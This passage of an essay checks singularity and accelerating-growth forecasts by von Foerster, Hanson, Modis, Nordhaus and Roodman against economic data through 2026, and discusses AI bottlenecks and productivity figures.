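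Even if we move the end date later by the 5.5-year margin of error and keep the other constants, the equation gives 33 billion people for November 2026, four times the real number.

The inventors of the "doomsday" equation did not expect the population to become infinite. TIME reported in 1960 that von Foerster was using the equation to draw attention to the dangers of accelerating growth. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that he expected some control mechanism to keep the population within bounds. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist at Rockefeller University, complained to Gibbs that von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. The equation does not, but von Foerster and his colleagues did write that keeping the population constant would require cutting the birth rate to about half its level at the time.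 According to Shendruk, the global birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960. The population is still growing by a little under 1% a year, partly because death rates also fell.

### Why more output stopped producing more people

Scott Alexander's essay *1960*, which credits most of its good ideas to Paul Christiano, explains the failure as a break in the feedback loop that Kremer modelled. People kept inventing things that raised output, but higher output no longer led to more people.

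The link broke in two stages. Populations can grow only so fast, because women can have only so many children. Christiano suggests that in England and the Netherlands, output began to grow faster than population could around 1650, so income per person rose. Later, couples began to have fewer children than they could afford. Machines such as tractors replaced some of the missing workers, but they could not invent better machines. A richer society could still get more researchers by sending a larger share of its people to university, but only up to a limit.

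Alexander published this account in 2019, long after the slowdown, so he did not predict it. His account does explain why output growth stopped accelerating at about the same time as population growth. On Christiano's list, the doubling of world output that ended around 1975 took 15 years, and the next took 20. The account also yields a testable prediction that growth should start to accelerate again if AI can do research, because a society could again turn output into researchers by building more machines.

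Companies are spending heavily on machines. Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, report that the five largest US technology firms invested $380 billion in capital in 2025 and were forecast to invest about twice that in 2026. They argue that these firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match, and infer that the firms expect a boom in which AI-sector productivity rises by a factor of about 2.7. But $380 billion is about 0.3% of world output, and many of the machines are used to answer customers' questions instead of doing research. The restored loop may exist on a small scale, but it would have to be much larger to have a visible effect on world growth.

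### Hanson's dates for the next growth mode

Three of Hanson's sample dates, 1963, 1976 and 1996, had passed before he published them, so they were never forecasts, but they are still evidence against the rules that produced them. In his preferred CES fit, he got 1976 and 1996 by assuming that world output grows by a similar amount in each mode. Those were the fit's two dates based on human history, and both failed. Its date based on animal brains, 2072, is still in the future, as are 2032 and 2066 from the four-term sum.

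We can already partly test the 2032 date. In the four-term sum, a new mode is added to the old one, so it should be visible before it becomes the largest. If the new mode doubled every four years, the slowest speed Hanson considered, it would be adding about 4 percentage points to world growth in 2026, and no increase close to that size has happened. If it doubled every year, it would be adding only a little over 1 point, which would be easy to miss. If it doubled every five weeks, nobody could detect it in growth figures until about a year before the transition.

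His own example of an onset, from the May 2000 text, gives slightly more warning. In that example, growth in 2041 is 6% above its previous rate, an increase of less than half a percentage point. With the same doubling time of 2.3 weeks and the same gradual takeover, the extra growth would be about 1.6 points in 2042, 7 points in 2043 and 30 points in 2044. About three and a half years after the first departure from trend, the economy would be doubling every year. But world growth often varies by a point or two, so few people would be sure of the change before 2043, when annual doubling would be less than two years away. Ordinary growth in 2026 therefore rules out a transition of this kind that began before about 2024, but gives almost no evidence about whether one will begin in 2028.

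In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* (2004), Hanson made another prediction that is easier to check, that the world was slowly approaching an industrial doubling time of about six years. In the CES fit, growth should have risen from about 5% a year then to nearly 6% now, and world output should have more than tripled since 2004, but it has roughly doubled. Part of the gap comes from his data, since De Long's adjustment for new kinds of goods adds about 0.7 percentage points a year to measured growth. Even with that adjustment, growth is about 4% and has not been rising. This is the clearest failure in Hanson's record, and it matters because his forecast of a doubling time of about two weeks starts from the six-year figure.

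The general forecast of a new mode within a century is much harder to test. A reader of Hanson's blog complained that if growth jumped in 2130, Hanson would be "right", but most people who had read the forecast would be dead. The wording also became harder to prove wrong. In May 2000, Hanson wrote that the world economy "will likely see" a dramatic change within the next century, while the version quoted on Cold Takes has "could see".

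Another reader of the blog made a more testable forecast, estimating that computers would be adding the equivalent of a billion human brains a year by 2025, which "should definitely be noticeable" in economic growth, and a trillion a year by 2033. The year 2025 has passed without an unmistakable effect on growth.

### Modis's missing milestones

If milestones had kept arriving at an exponential pace, several more should have appeared since the Internet. In a 2020 update, Modis wrote that the first three had been due in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none had appeared. Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, extended the list to five, due in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, and again found none. His logistic curve had predicted the next two for about 2033 and 2078, so he concluded that it was forecasting better than the exponential trend.

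In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) treats the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone comparable with the Internet, the transistor and the printing press, and expects the next around 2050 to 2052. AI came 28 years after the Internet milestone of 1995, while the exponential curve had forecast a gap of 14 years and the logistic curve 38. The logistic forecast was closer, but 28 years is still much shorter than the previous gap, so the milestones were still speeding up. Korotayev's hyperbola, which implies that the milestone after 1995 should have come around 2012, also did worse than the logistic curve.

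The revision also moved the peak of the bell-shaped curve. In the original analysis, the peak was at what was then the most recent milestone, in the 1990s. In the new one, it is three-quarters of the way from the Internet to AI, or about 2016 if we spread the years between them evenly. Adding about two decades of history moved the peak about two decades later. If the peak keeps moving with the present, a forecast that change is about to slow will look reasonable at any date.

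Whether these forecasts succeeded depends on what counts as a milestone, and Modis decides that. A defender of the exponential could nominate the smartphone for 2008, gene editing for 2015 and the Covid vaccines for 2020. Modis would answer that these are less important than the Internet or nuclear energy. He may be right, but he has no measurement to settle it, because he assumes that all his milestones are equally important. He also treated social media as too minor to be a milestone until Modis (2026) grouped it with AI and big data in a single entry.

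He tried to reduce the subjectivity by emailing more than 100 Nobel laureates for the 2025 paper, and he collected 128 events. But three of the four main lists came from his earlier study, one of them partly his own, and ChatGPT supplied the fourth, which he checked and edited. The distinguished scientists he names saw a list he had already made, and each suggested only one or two additions. ChatGPT's list is also a poor independent check, because it reflects what people have already written about history, possibly including earlier lists of milestones. Averaging the dates causes another problem, as one cluster of 19 events has an average date of 1896 even though it includes the First World War.

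A fairer test would have judges choose the milestones without knowing which dates the curves predict. The judges would also need to wait before assessing recent events, because early assessments can change. Modis wrote that nothing since the 1990s compared with the Internet, then changed his mind about 2023 within a few years.

### Nordhaus's tests

The Yale economist William Nordhaus asked what economic statistics should look like if a singularity were approaching, instead of using lists of events. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2017) defines a singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20% a year. His argument depends on how easily information technology can replace everything else that production needs, such as labour, energy and materials.

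In his simplest model, there are only two inputs, information capital and labour:

growth of output = c × (growth of capital + improvement in capital) + (1 − c) × growth of labour

Here c is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1%. In a competitive economy it equals capital's share of income. If firms can readily replace labour with capital (an elasticity of substitution above 1), c rises towards 1 as capital gets cheaper. Output then depends almost entirely on machines, which the economy can produce in ever greater numbers, and growth accelerates without limit. If the elasticity is below 1, c falls towards zero, and output eventually grows only as fast as labour, however fast computers improve.

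Nordhaus simulated an economy with a fixed workforce, an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour of 1.25, and capital that improves by 10% a year. After about 70 years, growth exceeds the range of his chart. Surprisingly, wages soar too, because total income becomes so large that labour's small share is still worth a lot, even though nearly all income goes to capital.

He also considered whether consumers might speed up growth by shifting their spending towards goods whose production is improving fastest. In US data since 1929, the goods whose prices fall fastest have instead tended to lose a little of their share of spending, which slows consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. So he concentrated on production and applied six tests. In July 2026, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updated part of the exercise with 12 indicators,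 three of them based on his tests.

| Nordhaus's test | Result in 2017 | Stanford tracker, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital readily replaces labour | Ambiguous | Left out as too hard to measure |
| Productivity growth is accelerating | Negative | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Positive | Strong evidence |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | Negative | Left out because the expected direction is unclear |
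| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Positive | Mild to strong evidence, depending on the measure |
| Statistics are missing rapid productivity growth | Negative | Left out for lack of regular data |

Nordhaus extended the trends from the two positive tests. In his simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital's share of income passes 80%. That share had been rising by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000, so it would reach 80% around 2100. Information capital would take more than a century to become that dominant. He concluded that the singularity was not near and was plausibly 100 years or more away.

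That date is less reliable than the tests themselves. In Nordhaus's model, capital's share rises faster as capital grows faster, so extrapolating in a straight line probably puts the crossing too late. More importantly, he could only measure the elasticity for machines that still needed people for most tasks. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity* accepted the tests as evidence against an early singularity. On economic arguments of this kind alone, they would put the chance of one by 2100 below 50%, but they still thought an early one had a meaningful probability.

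Of the Stanford tracker's 12 indicators, six are neutral, four show mild evidence of transformation and two show strong evidence. The researchers find "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". Output, productivity and primary energy use are neutral, while electricity generation and real interest rates are slightly high. In an earlier version of the tracker, when interest rates were neutral, Philip Trammell of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab said there was still little evidence of a rapid wave of automation.

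Even the two strong results do not show a recent change. The test compares each indicator with its trend level in 2010, and the evidence counts as strong if the latest figures are in the top 5% of what would be expected had the indicator stayed near that level. An indicator that was already rising before 2010 and kept rising can pass this test. The two that passed, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, were both rising long before chatbots.

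The researchers also disagree with Nordhaus, who looked for rising capital per unit of output. They think this ratio may rise at first, while machines multiply without yet automating much, but would eventually fall as each machine produced more.

### Whether slow tasks would hold back the rest

Forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth differ widely. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares two scenarios. In one, based on the economist Daron Acemoglu's work, AI adds a total of about 1.25% to output over ten years, or 0.12 points a year. In the other, from former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, growth reaches 30% a year or more by the end of the decade, roughly 250 times that figure.

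Much of the disagreement is about the tasks that machines cannot yet do. Suppose that making a product takes ten steps of equal length and AI makes nine of them instant. If the workers all move to the tenth step, output rises tenfold, but further improvements to the other nine steps don't raise it any more. This is Nordhaus's low-elasticity case, in which the slowest tasks limit output.

A tenfold rise would still be very large. Over 30 years, it would mean growth of about 8% a year, several times today's rate, before growth slowed again. Bottlenecks are therefore a stronger argument against endless acceleration than against a few decades of very fast growth. The speed of that growth depends on how quickly firms automate each step and how easily workers can move.

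Nordhaus uses the example of airline pilots to explain why the last step matters. Replacing one of two pilots doubles output per pilot, while replacing both makes it infinite because no pilots remain to limit production. He also considers the reply that people will keep inventing new tasks for themselves, as they always have. He thinks this could keep human work valuable for a long time, but not if superintelligent machines learned new tasks faster than people could invent them.

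Economists have not settled whether that will happen. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites a review by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who examined 12 arguments and gave even odds that AI would speed up growth about tenfold by the end of this century. Physical inputs could also be bottlenecks. *The Economics of p(doom)* lists electricity, cooling and the difficulty of making chips smaller, but assumes that enough investment would overcome them. That assumption matters a great deal because power stations take years to build, far longer than it takes to copy a program.

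### Growth at the end of 2026

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, or a little over 1% in three months, according to the government's revised estimate of 25 November (Axios, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, 2026). One quarter is too short to establish a trend, and the upward revision came partly from investment in the AI build-out. Building a data centre adds to output during construction, whether or not the AI it houses later raises productivity.

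Output per hour is a better guide. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, a gain at the low end of the range for the previous two years. The International Monetary Fund estimates that world output grew by a little over 3% in 2025. At that rate, it would double in about 22 years.

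Fortune (2026) reported in February that Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, saw a productivity revival in the data for 2025 and had found a small group of heavy AI users who finished tasks in hours instead of weeks. But in July his lab's tracker classed productivity growth as neutral. In March, The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* disputed the revival, partly because people had used generative AI in only 5.7% of working hours by mid-2025. Even if AI had doubled what people produced in those hours, total output would have been only about 6% higher, and this would have been a one-time gain rather than a lasting rise in the growth rate. AI use has probably grown since then, so this calculation explains weak growth in 2025 better than it predicts growth in 2027.

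The figures count most heavily against the idea that growth still follows the old hyperbola. A curve with Roodman's exponent of 0.55 that reaches infinity in 2047 should already be growing by about 9% a year. Starting from the observed rate of a little over 3%, the same exponent gives a date around 2080, about a decade later than a calculation based on growth in the 2010s. The date has moved later because growth has not accelerated. The figures do not refute Roodman's broader point that an economy able to reinvest in all its inputs is unstable, because people have not been reinvesting higher output in having more children.

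The slowdown in productivity growth also counts against Kurzweil's steady acceleration, at least if that acceleration should raise measured productivity. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics revisited* quotes his 2024 book, in which he accepts that productivity growth has slowed since the Internet revolution of the 1990s and calls this a great economic mystery. He could argue that the statistics miss much of the value of free digital services, but Nordhaus looked for such undercounting and found too little to hide a broad acceleration.

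The same figures fit the historians' view of the Industrial Revolution as a single break, but they would also be normal just before another break. In his report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson acknowledged that growth showed no sign of speeding up. He still considered growth above 30% a year plausible this century, because his argument depends on machines that can replace researchers. Aschenbrenner's forecast covers about three more years. Yudkowsky, quoted in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, mainly expects growth to stay at about 5% a year, with no economic warning before AI suddenly kills everyone.
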